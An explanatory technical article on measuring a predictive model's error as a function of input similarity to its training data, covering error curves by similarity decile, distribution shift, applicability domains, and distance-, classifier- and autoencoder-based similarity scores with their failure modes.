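# Measuring a model's error by similarity to its training data

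## Why average error is broken down by similarity

To measure a statistical or machine-learning model's error by similarity, a tester scores each test case by how close it is to the model's training data, then measures the error separately on the close cases and the distant ones. Testers more often report one average over the whole test set. That average depends on both how well the model does on each kind of case and how many of each kind the test set contains, so it can change with the mix of cases even when the model's error on each kind stays the same.

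### Predictors, errors and shifts

Here, "predictor" means a fitted model. It takes inputs describing a case, such as a patient's age and blood values or the structure of a molecule, and returns an estimate of an outcome. Medical papers often use "predictors" to mean the input variables instead. The training data, which medical papers call the development data, are the cases and their outcomes used to fit the model.

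Error is the distance between what the predictor returned and what happened. For outcomes with only two values, such as dead or alive, a common measure is the Brier score. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is coded as 1 or 0. A perfect predictor scores 0, and one that gives every case a probability of 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens.

Developers normally test a model first on held-back cases from the same source as its training data, which is called internal validation. A harder test uses external data, which Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2021) describe in *The Importance of Being External* as new data points from cohorts, facilities or repositories other than those used to develop the model. They note that models usually perform considerably worse on such data.

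Two kinds of change can produce such a drop. In covariate shift, the frequency of different inputs x, written p(x), changes, while the probability of each outcome y given the inputs, p(y|x), stays the same. For example, a hospital may start taking in older patients, while a patient of a given age and condition still faces the same risk as before. In concept shift, p(y|x) itself changes, so that patients with identical records face different risks at two hospitals. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) attributes concept shift to measurement error, user behaviour, and unrecorded factors whose distribution differs between the two settings.

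An input is called out-of-distribution (OOD) if it lies too far from the training data. Whether an input is OOD depends on the similarity score and the cutoff, and somebody has to choose both. Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, score the training cases as well and set the cutoff at a chosen percentile of those scores. If that is the 90th percentile, for example, a tenth of the training data also falls beyond the cutoff. They concede that the distinction between similar and dissimilar is rarely binary and depends on how strict one wishes to be.

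### The procedure in four steps

The tester needs a fitted predictor, its training data or a model of that data, and a test set, preferably external, with known outcomes.

1. Score: compute a similarity score for each test input, from the input alone.
2. Rank: order the test inputs from the most similar to the most dissimilar.
3. Cut: divide the ranking into ten groups of equal size, the similarity deciles. The tenth decile holds the most dissimilar inputs.
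4. Measure: compute the predictor's error within each decile and plot the ten values in order. The plot is the error curve.

The method uses outcomes only in the fourth step, so anyone can score a new case for similarity to the training data and see where it falls on the curve before its outcome is known.

Suppose a predictor's error is 0.05 in each of the first nine deciles of a test set and 0.25 in the tenth. If these errors are Brier scores, the predictor does no better in the tenth decile than a constant guess of 50%. The average error doesn't show this, because it is (9 × 0.05 + 0.25) / 10 = 0.07, only slightly worse than 0.05.

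Now the predictor is used somewhere else, where 40% of the inputs have similarity scores in the tenth decile's range. The average error becomes 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.13, nearly double what it was, although the predictor hasn't changed. For any share w of inputs from the tenth range, the average is 0.05 + 0.20w, so each further ten percentage points add 0.02. Someone with the error curve could have forecast this before seeing any outcomes from the new setting, by scoring the new inputs, counting how many fall into each range and weighting the old errors by those shares.

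The forecast assumes that the error within each range carries over to the new inputs, which rules out concept shift. It also assumes that the inputs within a range are of roughly the same sort in both places. This assumption is weakest for the tenth range, which has no outer edge, so the new inputs there may lie much further out than anything in the test set. Finally, the forecast requires keeping the cut points from the test set. If the tester instead ranked the new inputs and divided them into ten new groups, four of the groups would have an error of 0.25, and the tenth group's error would be no higher than the seventh's.

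The Brier score is an average over cases, so the score for a whole dataset equals the average of the scores for its parts, weighted by their size. Azizmalayeri and colleagues give a short proof. The AUC, another common measure, lacks this property because it is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case ranks above a randomly chosen negative one, and many of those pairs contain cases from two different deciles.

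A tester can also break down average error by attributes such as age, sex or hospital, but has to think of the right attribute beforehand. Another option is to search directly for groups on which the model does badly. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) presents SHIFT, a framework that looks for subgroups with a large loss of performance, after a domain expert has set the smallest subgroup and the smallest loss worth reporting. Similarity is cruder because it places all inputs on one axis. But it gives the tester a reason to expect larger errors on the inputs least similar to the training data, even before measuring them, because the predictor had few examples like them to fit.

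### The applicability domain in chemistry

Chemists needed this idea early on. A quantitative structure–activity relationship (QSAR) model predicts a property of a molecule, such as its toxicity, from its structure. Regulators would like to use these predictions where no laboratory test exists, so they need to know the model's applicability domain, which is the range of molecules for which its predictions are reliable.

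In November 2004 the member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) agreed on five pieces of information that should accompany a QSAR model offered for regulatory use. The third item in the OECD's *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2004) is "a defined domain of applicability". According to an explanatory note, this is needed because such models are simplifications that can predict reliably only for certain types of chemical structure, physicochemical property and mechanism of action. National guidance has adopted this condition. In Britain, COM, the government's advisory committee on mutagenicity, recommends relying on a model's prediction of whether a substance damages genes only if the substance falls within the model's domain.

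Nearly two decades of use showed that a sound model could still produce predictions unfit for a regulator's purpose. The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) therefore adds a check on each prediction to the check on the model. If a substance is clearly outside the model's domain, the assessor should normally not consider the prediction further. If it is near the boundary, the assessor should allow for more uncertainty. The assessor should also examine how well the model performs on similar substances. The framework does not prescribe how to define the domain.

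It also states that developers should measure performance inside the domain they have declared, and that a narrower domain generally gives better figures. A performance figure such as average error is therefore close to meaningless without its domain, because a developer can improve it by declaring a narrower one.

A declared domain does not show how error varies on either side of its boundary. Two models may both have an error of 0.05 inside their domains, while one fails just beyond the boundary and the other's error rises slowly. A curve of error against similarity shows this difference, so it can also help set the boundary as an operating limit, beyond which the predictor's output is sent to a human reviewer or discarded.

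### The case-mix problem in medicine

Clinical researchers reached the same conclusion from a different problem. A predictor may do worse at a new hospital because it was fitted to chance patterns in its training data. But a good predictor may also do worse there if the hospital's case mix, the make-up of its patient group, is different. A single figure from an external test cannot distinguish between these two causes.

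Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues (2015), in *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies*, proposed measuring the difference in case mix before interpreting performance. If the new patients closely resemble the old ones, the test concerns reproducibility, which is whether the predictor works again on the same kind of patient. If they differ, it concerns transportability to another kind. To find out which, the researchers fitted a second model that predicts, from a patient's characteristics and outcome, whether the patient belongs to the old sample or the new one. An AUC near 0.5 for this model means that the two samples are nearly indistinguishable.

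For example, one model that predicts deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in the leg, was fitted to 1,295 patients and tested on three further samples.

| Sample | Patients | AUC for telling it from the training data | Patients with a clot | AUC of the predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 1,295 | – | 22% | 0.79 |
| First test sample | 791 | 0.56 | 16% | 0.76 |
| Second test sample | 1,028 | 0.71 | 13% | 0.82 |
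| Third test sample | 1,756 | 0.68 | 23% | 0.85 |

The predictor ranked patients better in the two samples that were less similar to the training data. Debray and colleagues had expected this because the predicted risks in those samples were more spread out, and patients are easier to rank when their risks are far apart. A different case mix can therefore make a predictor look better or worse. In the third sample, the predictor had its highest AUC, but its predicted risks were systematically too low.

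Patients in the first sample were almost the same as the training patients and had almost the same average predicted risk, but 16% of them had a clot, compared with 22% of the training patients, so the predictions were too high. Concept shift would produce this pattern of similar inputs with different outcomes, and a similarity score that uses only the inputs would not have detected it.

*Targeted validation* (Sperrin, Riley and colleagues, 2022) makes a related argument, that the value of a test depends on where the model will be used. Its example is T-MACS, which predicts heart attack in people who come to an emergency department with chest pain. The developers built T-MACS on data from a Manchester hospital and tested it in other Manchester hospitals. Those tests are the right evidence for using it in Manchester, but they have limited value for London. A further test in Australia and New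 Zealand offers little evidence for either city, though it would be very useful to a hospital in Sydney. Likewise, 0.07 and 0.13 in the worked example above are both correct averages, each for its own population.

One way to account for case mix is to score whole datasets for their similarity to the training data. Cabitza and colleagues did this with a model that diagnoses COVID-19 from routine blood tests, which they tested on eight external datasets from three continents. They report a correlation of 0.38 between similarity and performance, which is conventionally considered moderate and corresponds to about 14% of the variation in performance. But with only one similarity score per dataset, we can't tell which patients the model fails on. Another approach is to reweight the external patients so that they resemble the training data. This gives a fair estimate of performance for the original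 population, but it gives little weight to the patients who differ most from that population.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues instead scored each Dutch heart-valve patient's similarity to the training data and charted the error for each decile of similarity. How much the error in the least similar deciles matters depends on where the model will be used. If it will stay at the hospitals where it was developed, high error on unusual patients from elsewhere is less of a worry, especially if a filter catches the few who turn up. If it will move to the hospital those patients come from, they are part of the population it has to serve. Azizmalayeri and colleagues also warn that this analysis is of little use when the external data closely match the training data, since even the least similar tenth of a test set may then be close to the training data.

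### Where error rises, and why

An error curve shows where along the similarity axis a predictor's error rises. It does not show why. The formula that *Who experiences large model decay and why?* uses for the change in average error between an old setting, 0, and a new one, 1, makes the gap visible:

E₁[ℓ] − E₀[ℓ] = (E₁[Z₀] − E₀[Z₀]) + E₁[Z₁ − Z₀]

Here ℓ is the error on a case, and Z₀ and Z₁ are the expected errors for a given input under the old and new relations between inputs and outcomes. The first term is the effect of covariate shift, and the second is the effect of concept shift. In the worked example, the first term accounts for the whole increase of 0.06. If the mix of inputs had stayed the same and the error had risen by 0.06 in every range, the average would also have gone from 0.07 to 0.13, but the second term would have accounted for the whole increase. Comparing error curves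 from both settings, cut at the same scores, would distinguish these two cases.

A single curve that climbs from 0.05 to 0.25 is harder to interpret. The predictor may have had too few training examples where the error is high, or the relation between inputs and outcomes may be different there. The outcomes may also be harder for anyone to predict. A patient whose true risk is 50% has an expected Brier score of 0.25 even if the predictor gets the risk exactly right.

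*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* partly separates these causes. It splits a loss of performance into three terms, using the inputs that both settings share. The first term covers the shift from the training inputs to the shared inputs, the second covers any change in the relation between inputs and outcomes on the shared inputs, and the third covers the shift from the shared inputs to inputs that were rare or absent in training. The old and new relations can be compared only on the shared inputs, because only those have outcomes from both settings. The most dissimilar decile may contain hardly any shared inputs, and then a changed relation can't be distinguished from a shortage of training examples.

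## Scoring similarity with distances and classifiers

An error curve is only as good as the similarity score used to order the test inputs. The same patient can be in the first decile under one score and in the tenth under another. Most scores are distances. To compute one, the tester must choose which numbers describe an input, how to measure the distance between two inputs, and how to combine an input's distances from thousands of training cases into a single number. Other scores come from a classifier that estimates which dataset an input belongs to.

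### Nearest neighbours

The simplest score is the distance from a new input to the closest training case. If p numbers describe each input, the usual choice is the Euclidean distance:

d(a, b) = √[(a₁ − b₁)² + … + (aₚ − bₚ)²]

The tester computes this distance to every training case and keeps the smallest. A value of 0 means that the training data contain an identical case, and there is no upper limit. Larger values mean less similar inputs, so the tester ranks inputs from the smallest distance to the largest.

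Distances depend on the units of each variable. Recording height in millimetres instead of metres would make it dominate every other variable. Testers therefore usually standardise each variable before computing distances, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both computed on the training data.

A single close neighbour is weak evidence that an input is familiar. *Estimation of local training data point densities* (Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two new points that lie equally far from their nearest training point. Both get the same nearest-neighbour score, although one has eight similar training points around it and the other has only one. A data-entry error can also distort the score, since one training patient with a recorded age of 180 makes the next such error look familiar.

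The k-nearest-neighbour (k-NN) score uses the distance to the k-th closest training case instead. With k = 10, a single nearby record is not enough to make an input score as similar. But if k is too large, inputs from small groups in the training data start to score as dissimilar. If the data include 40 dialysis patients and k is 50, at least 10 of a new dialysis patient's 50 nearest neighbours must come from outside the group, which can raise the patient's distance score even if they are typical of the group.

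The best k grows with the size of the training data. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tried ten values between 1 and 5,000 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The best value was 1,000 with the full collection and 10 with a random 1% of it. Averaging the distances to the k nearest cases worked about as well as using only the distance to the k-th.

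Schumacher and colleagues instead fix a radius and count the training points within it. This separates well-supported inputs from poorly supported ones, but every input with no training points inside the radius scores zero. If more than a tenth of the test inputs score zero, the count alone can't determine which of them belong in the tenth decile. *Analysis of machine learning prediction reliability based on sampling distance evaluation* (Askanazi and Grinberg, 2024) avoids choosing either k or a radius. It combines the distances to all training points into an average sampling density around the new point and uses the inverse of that density as the score.

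### Tanimoto similarity for molecules

Chemists often describe a molecule by its fingerprint, a list of the structural features it contains, such as particular arrangements of neighbouring atoms. Tanimoto similarity is the number of features two molecules share, divided by the number that at least one of them has. If one fingerprint has 40 features, another has 50 and they share 30, the similarity is

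30 / (40 + 50 − 30) = 30 / 60 = 0.5

The Tanimoto distance is 1 minus the similarity, so it is also 0.5 here. It runs from 0 for identical fingerprints to 1 for fingerprints that share no features. Features that both molecules lack don't count, which is sensible because any two small molecules lack thousands of the same features.

Schyman, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *vNN Web Server for ADMET Predictions*, built this distance into the predictor. An ordinary k-NN predictor averages the measured values of the k most similar molecules, so it always returns an answer, even if none of them is very similar. Their variable nearest neighbour method averages only over training molecules within a set Tanimoto distance, giving closer ones more weight, and makes no prediction if there are none.

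Schyman and colleagues chose the cutoff distance for each property by cross-validation, which splits the training data into parts and predicts each part with a model fitted to the others. The cutoffs ranged from 0.4 for damage to liver cells to 0.7 for blocking hERG, an ion channel in the heart. A molecule whose nearest training molecule is at distance 0.6 would therefore get a prediction from the hERG model but not from the liver model. They stress that the cutoff has to be set again for each type of fingerprint and each training set.

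Tanimoto similarity gives every feature the same weight. Two molecules with 50 features each that share 48 of them have a similarity of 48/52, or 0.92. If one of the four unshared features makes a molecule toxic, that difference barely lowers the score. The method depends on molecules with similar structures behaving similarly. Where they don't, errors can be large even in the most similar decile.

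### Mahalanobis distance

Euclidean distance can also be misleading when variables are correlated. Suppose two standardised variables, such as height and weight, have a correlation of 0.9. The point (2, 2) represents a tall, heavy person, and (2, −2) represents an equally tall person who is very light. Both points have a Euclidean distance of 2.83 from the mean, but the second is far rarer.

The Mahalanobis distance takes this into account by using the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each variable varies and how the variables vary together:

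D(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Here μ is the mean of the training data. In the example, Σ has 1 on the diagonal and 0.9 elsewhere, and the formula reduces to

D² = (x₁² + x₂² − 1.8x₁x₂) / 0.19

For (2, 2) this gives D² = 0.8/0.19 = 4.2, so D is about 2.1. For (2, −2) it gives D² = 15.2/0.19 = 80, so D is about 8.9. The formula divides the distance in each direction by the standard deviation of the training data in that direction. Along the diagonal where height and weight rise together, the variance is 1.9. In the perpendicular direction, the variance is only 0.1, so a step of the same length gives a D more than four times as large.

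Askanazi and Grinberg make a similar correction to distances between pairs of points. They decorrelate the variables with the Gram–Schmidt procedure, which takes them in turn and subtracts from each the part that the earlier ones account for. In four of their datasets, decorrelating the variables and weighting them by importance turned a weak or absent relation between distance and error into a strong one. Most of the improvement came from the decorrelation.

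The score needs only a mean and a covariance matrix, so a developer can share it without sharing the training cases. But it assumes that the data form a single cloud around their mean. If half the training patients are about 5 years old and the other half about 75, the mean age is about 40, and a 40-year-old gets the best possible score for age even though the nearest training patient is about 35 years away. A nearest-neighbour score would reflect that gap. Inverting the covariance matrix can also be numerically unstable, as Sun and colleagues point out, for instance when two variables are near copies of each other.

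For predictors that sort inputs into classes, testers often compute a mean for each class and score an input by its distance to the closest mean. They usually compute one covariance matrix for all the classes. This method assumes that every class follows a normal distribution with the same spread.

In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) examined what happens when image classifiers violate these assumptions. They applied the score to each network's internal features, the numbers it computes just before its output. They set the cutoff so that 95% of images from the familiar classes passed, then measured what share of foreign images also passed. The share was 58.2% for a network called SwinV2 and 31.3% for another network, a vision transformer, even though SwinV2 classified images more accurately (87.1% against 84.5%).

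The difference came largely from the length of the feature vector, which is its distance from zero. If the features followed the assumed normal distributions, this length would vary little within a class. In SwinV2 it varied widely, and images with long vectors got large distances whether they were familiar or not. Plain black or single-colour images produce weak activations and short vectors, so they were often classified as familiar. Müller and Hein divide each feature vector by its length before computing anything else, which improved detection consistently across 44 networks.

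### The dissimilarity index for maps

Meyer and Pebesma (2021), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, developed a score for environmental maps. A typical model learns from field samples at a limited number of places and then predicts, say, a soil property for every pixel of a continent from climate data. Many pixels have climates that no sample covers. The dissimilarity index (DI) measures how far each one is from the samples:

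1. Standardise each variable with its training mean and standard deviation.
2. Multiply it by its importance in the fitted model, for example the increase in error when its values are shuffled.
3. Find the distance dₖ from the new location k to the nearest training point in this weighted space. Geographic distance plays no part.
4. Divide by d̄, the average distance between all pairs of training points, so that DIₖ = dₖ / d̄.

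In their illustration, a new point lies 114.05 from its nearest training point, and the average distance between training points is 124.1. Dividing the first distance by the second gives a DI of 0.92, which has no units. A DI above 1 means that the new point is further from its nearest training point than training points are from each other on average.

In a simulated map of Europe, weighting the variables by importance raised the DI's correlation with the true error from 0.62 to 0.71. The importance values ranged from 1.5 to 12, so a difference of one standard deviation in the most important variable counted eight times as much as the same difference in the least important one.

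Meyer and Pebesma take the cutoff from cross-validation. They also compute a DI for each training point, using its distance to the nearest training point in a different fold. The cutoff is the largest of these values after removing outliers, defined as those more than 1.5 interquartile ranges above the 75th percentile. If the middle half of the values runs from 0.1 to 0.3, for instance, the cutoff can't exceed 0.3 + 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. They call the locations within the cutoff the area of applicability. They expect the average cross-validation error to hold there because cross-validation tested the model at distances up to about the cutoff.

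The cutoff therefore depends on how the developer made the folds. Meyer and Pebesma simulated 500 training points in 50 clusters. With random folds, most points had a close neighbour from their own cluster in another fold, so the distances were short and the cutoff was low. When they left out whole clusters at a time, the area of applicability was much larger, but the error was also higher.

| Folds | Error in cross-validation | True error inside the area | Area of applicability |
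|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.019 | 0.022 | Smaller |
| Whole clusters | 0.036 | 0.046 | Larger |

The errors are root mean square errors, the square root of the average squared error. Each estimate was roughly right for its own area, though somewhat optimistic. The same issue arises when patients are clustered in hospitals. Random folds test the model on other patients from the hospitals it was trained on, while leaving out one hospital at a time tests it at larger distances from the training data.

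Meyer and Pebesma list weaknesses of the index. Taking the logarithm of a variable changes the distances, but it does not change the predictions of a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, because the trees use only the order of the values. Two testers with the same predictions can therefore get different rankings. Different measures of importance also give different results, and the weighting has no formal statistical justification. The index may also ignore a variable that hardly varied in training. If all the training samples came from the lowlands, the model may give altitude no importance, and the index would then ignore altitude when scoring a mountain.

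The index can also be low because of a single nearby training point, so Schumacher and colleagues propose also reporting the number of training points within a radius equal to the DI cutoff. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) describes free software that computes the index, the count and the area of applicability.

### Classifiers and density ratios

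Debray and colleagues used a classifier called a membership model to tell training patients from external ones. This kind of classifier can also score single inputs if the tester fits it without the outcomes.

For an input x, the classifier returns a probability c(x) that x came from the training data. If the probabilities are accurate, Bayes' rule turns them into a density ratio, which compares how common such inputs are in the two datasets:

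p_train(x) / p_ext(x) = [c(x) / (1 − c(x))] × (n_ext / n_train)

The last factor corrects for the sizes of the two samples. With 1,000 training cases, 500 external cases and c(x) = 0.8, the ratio is (0.8/0.2) × (500/1,000) = 2, so inputs like x are twice as common in the training data as in the external data. Testers can rank inputs by this ratio or use it to reweight the external patients.

The most common membership model is logistic regression, in which the logarithm of the odds c/(1 − c) is a straight-line function of the inputs. Such a model can't represent many shifts. Suppose a variable has mean 0 in both datasets, but a standard deviation of 1 in the training data and 2 in the external data, with a normal distribution in each. The true density ratio is

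2 × exp(−3x²/8)

It equals 2 at the mean and falls to about 0.07 at x = 3 and x = −3. A straight line can't fall on both sides, so with enough data the fitted slope is close to zero and every input gets nearly the same score. Adding x² as a second variable would solve the problem in this example. More flexible classifiers can find curved shifts without an added variable, but they can also memorise which dataset each case came from. The tester should therefore score each case with a model fitted to other cases.

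A better classifier doesn't solve every problem, because its score estimates a density ratio rather than a distance. Suppose both datasets are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, but the training mean is 0 and the external mean is 3. The true ratio is exp(4.5 − 3x), which is about 90 at the training mean and about 730,000 at x = −3. An input three standard deviations from the training mean therefore scores as far more similar to the training data than the mean does. Azizmalayeri and colleagues found this kind of misranking in a two-dimensional simulation, where logistic regression sometimes gave higher similarity to points further from the training data. They attribute it to the model's linearity, but the logarithm of the true ratio in the example above is also linear, so a perfect classifier would produce the same ranking.

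The ratio also can't be used to detect inputs that are rare in both datasets. If the two datasets have identical distributions, it equals 1 for every patient, however unusual.

Each new external dataset needs a new classifier, because the classifier compares the training data with that dataset. The same patient can get a high score when the comparison is with one hospital and a low score when it is with another, so error curves from two hospitals are not on the same scale. Fitting the classifier also requires access to both datasets at once, which privacy rules may prevent. Azizmalayeri and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer an autoencoder, a network that is fitted once to the training data and scores new patients by its reconstruction error. The Mahalanobis distance has the same advantage.

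### Raw inputs, weighted inputs or internal features

A distance depends on the space in which it is measured. Distances between raw inputs count every difference, including those unrelated to the outcome. Weighting the inputs by importance, as the dissimilarity index does, makes the distance reflect what the predictor uses. Neither approach works well for photographs, because shifting a picture by a few pixels changes nearly every raw value but not the content. Testers therefore often measure the distance between images using a neural network's internal features.

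Sun and colleagues tested the k-NN score on a network trained to sort small photographs into ten classes. With this score, 29% of foreign images passed as familiar, compared with 38% for the Mahalanobis distance on the same network. On ImageNet the figures were 55% and 87%. But they had divided each feature vector by its length for the k-NN score, and in a separate test this step alone cut the share of foreign images that passed by about 61%. When Müller and Hein later normalised the features for the Mahalanobis distance as well, they reported that it outperformed nearest-neighbour scores. Feature preparation seems to matter at least as much as the choice between the two formulas. All these experiments measured how well a score tells two collections of images apart, not whether the predictor makes more errors on distant inputs.

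### Crowding in high dimension

Models often have a thousand or more internal features, and with that many dimensions, distances between inputs tend to be similar. If inputs have d independent features, each with a standard normal distribution, the squared distance between two random inputs has a mean of 2d and a standard deviation of √(8d), so the mean grows faster than the spread. If a foreign input differs from the training data by three standard deviations in one feature, its expected squared distance from a training case increases by 9, regardless of the number of features.

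| Features | Mean squared distance | Standard deviation | Added by the foreign feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| 100 | 200 | 28 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 89 | 9 |

The foreign input stands out when there are two features, but with a thousand, the 9 disappears in the ordinary variation. Real features are usually correlated, so the data vary in fewer directions than there are features, and the crowding is milder. Meyer and Pebesma say that weighting features by importance also reduces it, since unimportant features then add little to the distance.

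Ideally, the tester would keep only the features in which foreign inputs differ from the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that only a few features are useful for telling them apart, and that finding those features generally takes examples of the foreign inputs. A tester with external data has some examples, but the features that distinguish one hospital's patients from the training data may not work for another hospital.

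### Foreign inputs with familiar features

Distances between internal features can also miss unfamiliar inputs, because a network trained to separate classes may discard information that doesn't help to separate them. If a network learned from adult X-rays to distinguish healthy lungs from diseased ones, it may give a child's X-ray almost the same features as an adult's. The distance between those features is then too small to distinguish the two. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) calls it feature collapse when a network maps unfamiliar inputs to the same region of feature space as familiar ones.

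Inputs from an entirely different domain tend to be far from the training data. According to *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), the harder cases are inputs from the same domain that belong to none of the training classes, such as an otherwise ordinary X-ray that shows an unfamiliar disease. These tend to be close to the training data.

Switching from one distance to another may not help. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) analyses networks whose features vary almost entirely along the few directions that separate the training classes. If foreign inputs also vary little outside those directions, and resemble familiar inputs along them, the k-NN and Mahalanobis scores both fail. The Mahalanobis distance magnifies small differences in directions where the training data barely vary, but testers usually limit this magnification by adding a small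 constant to the variances to keep the matrix inverse stable. The paper doesn't claim that every score would fail, and its argument doesn't apply where features vary in many directions.

One remedy is to constrain the network during training so that distances between features stay in proportion to distances between inputs. For a network that maps x to features h(x), the bi-Lipschitz condition requires that, for any two inputs,

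L₁ · d(x₁, x₂) ≤ ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖ ≤ L₂ · d(x₁, x₂), with 0 < L₁ < L₂

The lower bound prevents collapse. If L₁ is 0.5, two inputs at distance 10 must have features at least 5 apart. The upper bound keeps the features of similar inputs close together. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) says the network needs this to generalise.

The condition still requires someone to choose the input distance d, which is the problem that internal features were meant to solve. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) notes that choosing d is difficult for high-dimensional data, and that a common way of imposing the condition corresponds to plain Euclidean distance. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) found that imposing the condition reduced collapse, but that also training the network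 to reconstruct its input did not prevent it. Keeping information that is irrelevant to the task can also do harm. A network that reads handwritten digits performed worse on coloured digits when it was forced to keep colour in its features. The condition also has to be imposed during training, so it does not help a tester who receives a finished predictor.

How much collapse distorts an error curve depends on what the network discarded. If age makes no difference to how the disease looks, the predictor will do as well on children as on adults, and ranking the children as familiar does no harm. If age does matter, the children will have high errors but fall in the most similar deciles, so the curve may be flat or slope the wrong way. A tester can check for this by scoring the same inputs in both spaces and separately measuring the error on those that are far from the training data in the raw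 inputs but close to it in the internal features.

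## Autoencoder reconstruction error as a similarity score

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its input after compressing it into a much shorter list of numbers. Azizmalayeri and colleagues use one to score patients. If the network reproduces a patient's record badly, they treat the patient as dissimilar to the training data.

### Compress, rebuild, compare

Scoring an input x, a list of n numbers, takes three steps:

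1. The encoder g compresses x into a code of d numbers, where d is smaller than n.
2. The decoder h turns the code back into n numbers, giving the copy x̂ = h(g(x)).
3. The tester computes the reconstruction error, which is the average squared difference between the input and its copy.

error(x) = [(x₁ − x̂₁)² + … + (xₙ − x̂ₙ)²] / n

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimize this error on average over the training data, without using outcomes. The code can be very short. For example, in *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) compressed 588 numbers about each intensive-care patient into 15.

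A code that short can't store every number separately, so the network has to rely on regularities in the training data. In the earlier example, standardised height and weight have a correlation of 0.9. A linear network with a one-number code stores the average of the two and returns that average for both. It copies the tall, heavy person at (2, 2) exactly. The tall, very light person at (2, −2) doesn't fit the pattern that the code depends on. Their average is 0, so the copy is (0, 0) and the error is (4 + 4)/2 = 4.

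A non-linear network can also learn curved patterns. Suppose the training data lie along the curve x₂ = x₁², with x₁ spread evenly from −2 to 2. Their mean is (0, 1.33), about 1.04 from the nearest point on the curve. The Mahalanobis distance gives the mean the best possible score, even though no training data lie there. An autoencoder that returns only points on the curve would reconstruct the mean with a mean squared error of at least 0.54.

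### The case for autoencoders

Azizmalayeri and colleagues prefer autoencoders to the membership models described earlier because autoencoders are non-linear and because a hospital can fit one once and share it without sharing its patients' records.

The researchers compared the two methods in the two-dimensional simulation mentioned earlier. They drew a training set from a normal distribution and fitted an autoencoder to it. They also fitted logistic regressions to distinguish the training set from other datasets with different means and covariances. They then used both methods to score points across the plane. The autoencoder's similarity score fell smoothly with distance from the training data, whereas logistic regression misranked some remote points.

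A two-dimensional counterexample is enough to show that logistic regression can misrank points, but two-dimensional examples can't establish that autoencoders generally rank points correctly. A plot can cover the whole area of interest in two dimensions, but a grid with ten values for each of 15 variables has 10¹⁵ points, too many to inspect.

The simulation is also weak evidence for the benefit of non-linearity, because the Mahalanobis distance already ranks points from a normal distribution by their density. Scoring a curved training set with both methods would have been a better test.

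### Remote inputs with perfect copies

Compression helps reconstruction error reveal unusual combinations of values, but it can also hide extreme ones. Suppose the training points lie densely along the line y = x, from (−3, −3) to (3, 3). A linear autoencoder with a one-number code again stores the average of the two coordinates and outputs that average for both.

| Input | Copy | Reconstruction error | Distance to nearest training point |
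|---|---|---|---|
| (100, 100) | (100, 100) | 0 | 137 |
| (1, −1) | (0, 0) | 1 | 1.4 |

The autoencoder ranks the remote point, (100, 100), as more similar to the training data than the nearby one. It gives (100, 100) the best possible score, the same as it gives the training points.

Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, prove that every fully trained linear autoencoder has zero reconstruction error on some points arbitrarily far from its training data. A network with a d-number code perfectly copies any point in the flat space spanned by the d directions in which the training data vary most. That space extends without limit beyond the data, so with a 15-number code there are 15 independent directions in which a point can move away from every training point while the error stays at zero.

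Non-linear networks can behave the same way. Many use ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. In the example above, one such unit could compute x₁ + x₂ + 6, which is never negative on the training data. The decoder then subtracts 6 and halves the result. This network still copies (100, 100) perfectly. At (−100, −100), however, the unit returns zero, so the copy is (−3, −3) and the error is 9,409. The network therefore detects remote points in only one direction.

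Bouman and Heskes explain why larger ReLU networks can also fail. Beyond the edge of the data, there may be no units left to switch on or off, so the network is linear from there outward. They trained small networks on two-dimensional data and found areas well outside the training points where the networks reconstructed inputs almost perfectly. In one case, the error there was lower than in much of the area the data occupied.

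They also tried sigmoid units, whose output levels off for very large and very small inputs. With a single cluster of data, the region of low reconstruction error ended where the data ended. With two clusters, a band of low error appeared between them, so an input from neither cluster could have a lower error than many training points.

For a test on images, they trained an autoencoder with a two-number code on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s. They then decoded each code in a grid into an image and measured how well the network copied that image. One image that resembled none of the three digits had an error of 0.014, while the lowest error on any training digit was 8.47. A network trained on 0s and 1s had an error of 0.022 on a mixture of the two, compared with at least 1.61 on the real digits.

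These images show that such inputs exist, but not how often a tester will meet them. Bouman and Heskes were looking for failures, and the decoder had produced the images. One area of low error contained 1s drawn at an unusual slant, which a user would probably want to accept. The failures also depended on the choice of digits and on the random numbers used to start training. Some disappeared after one pass through the data and came back after the next.

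An autoencoder can also reconstruct real inputs well when they are unlike its training data. In *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026) point out that a network trained on the same three digits may copy a 1 well. They attribute this to the combinations a network can form. If a linear network perfectly copies one group of patients that varies along one direction and another group that varies along a second, it must also copy every sum of the two. For example, if some training patients have high kidney values and others have high liver values, but none has both, the network would still perfectly copy a patient with both.

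A longer code makes this problem more likely, but a code that is too short causes the opposite problem. Yamaç and colleagues show that a network with too little capacity may keep the variation that all groups share and drop the variation specific to one group. Familiar patients from that group then get high errors.

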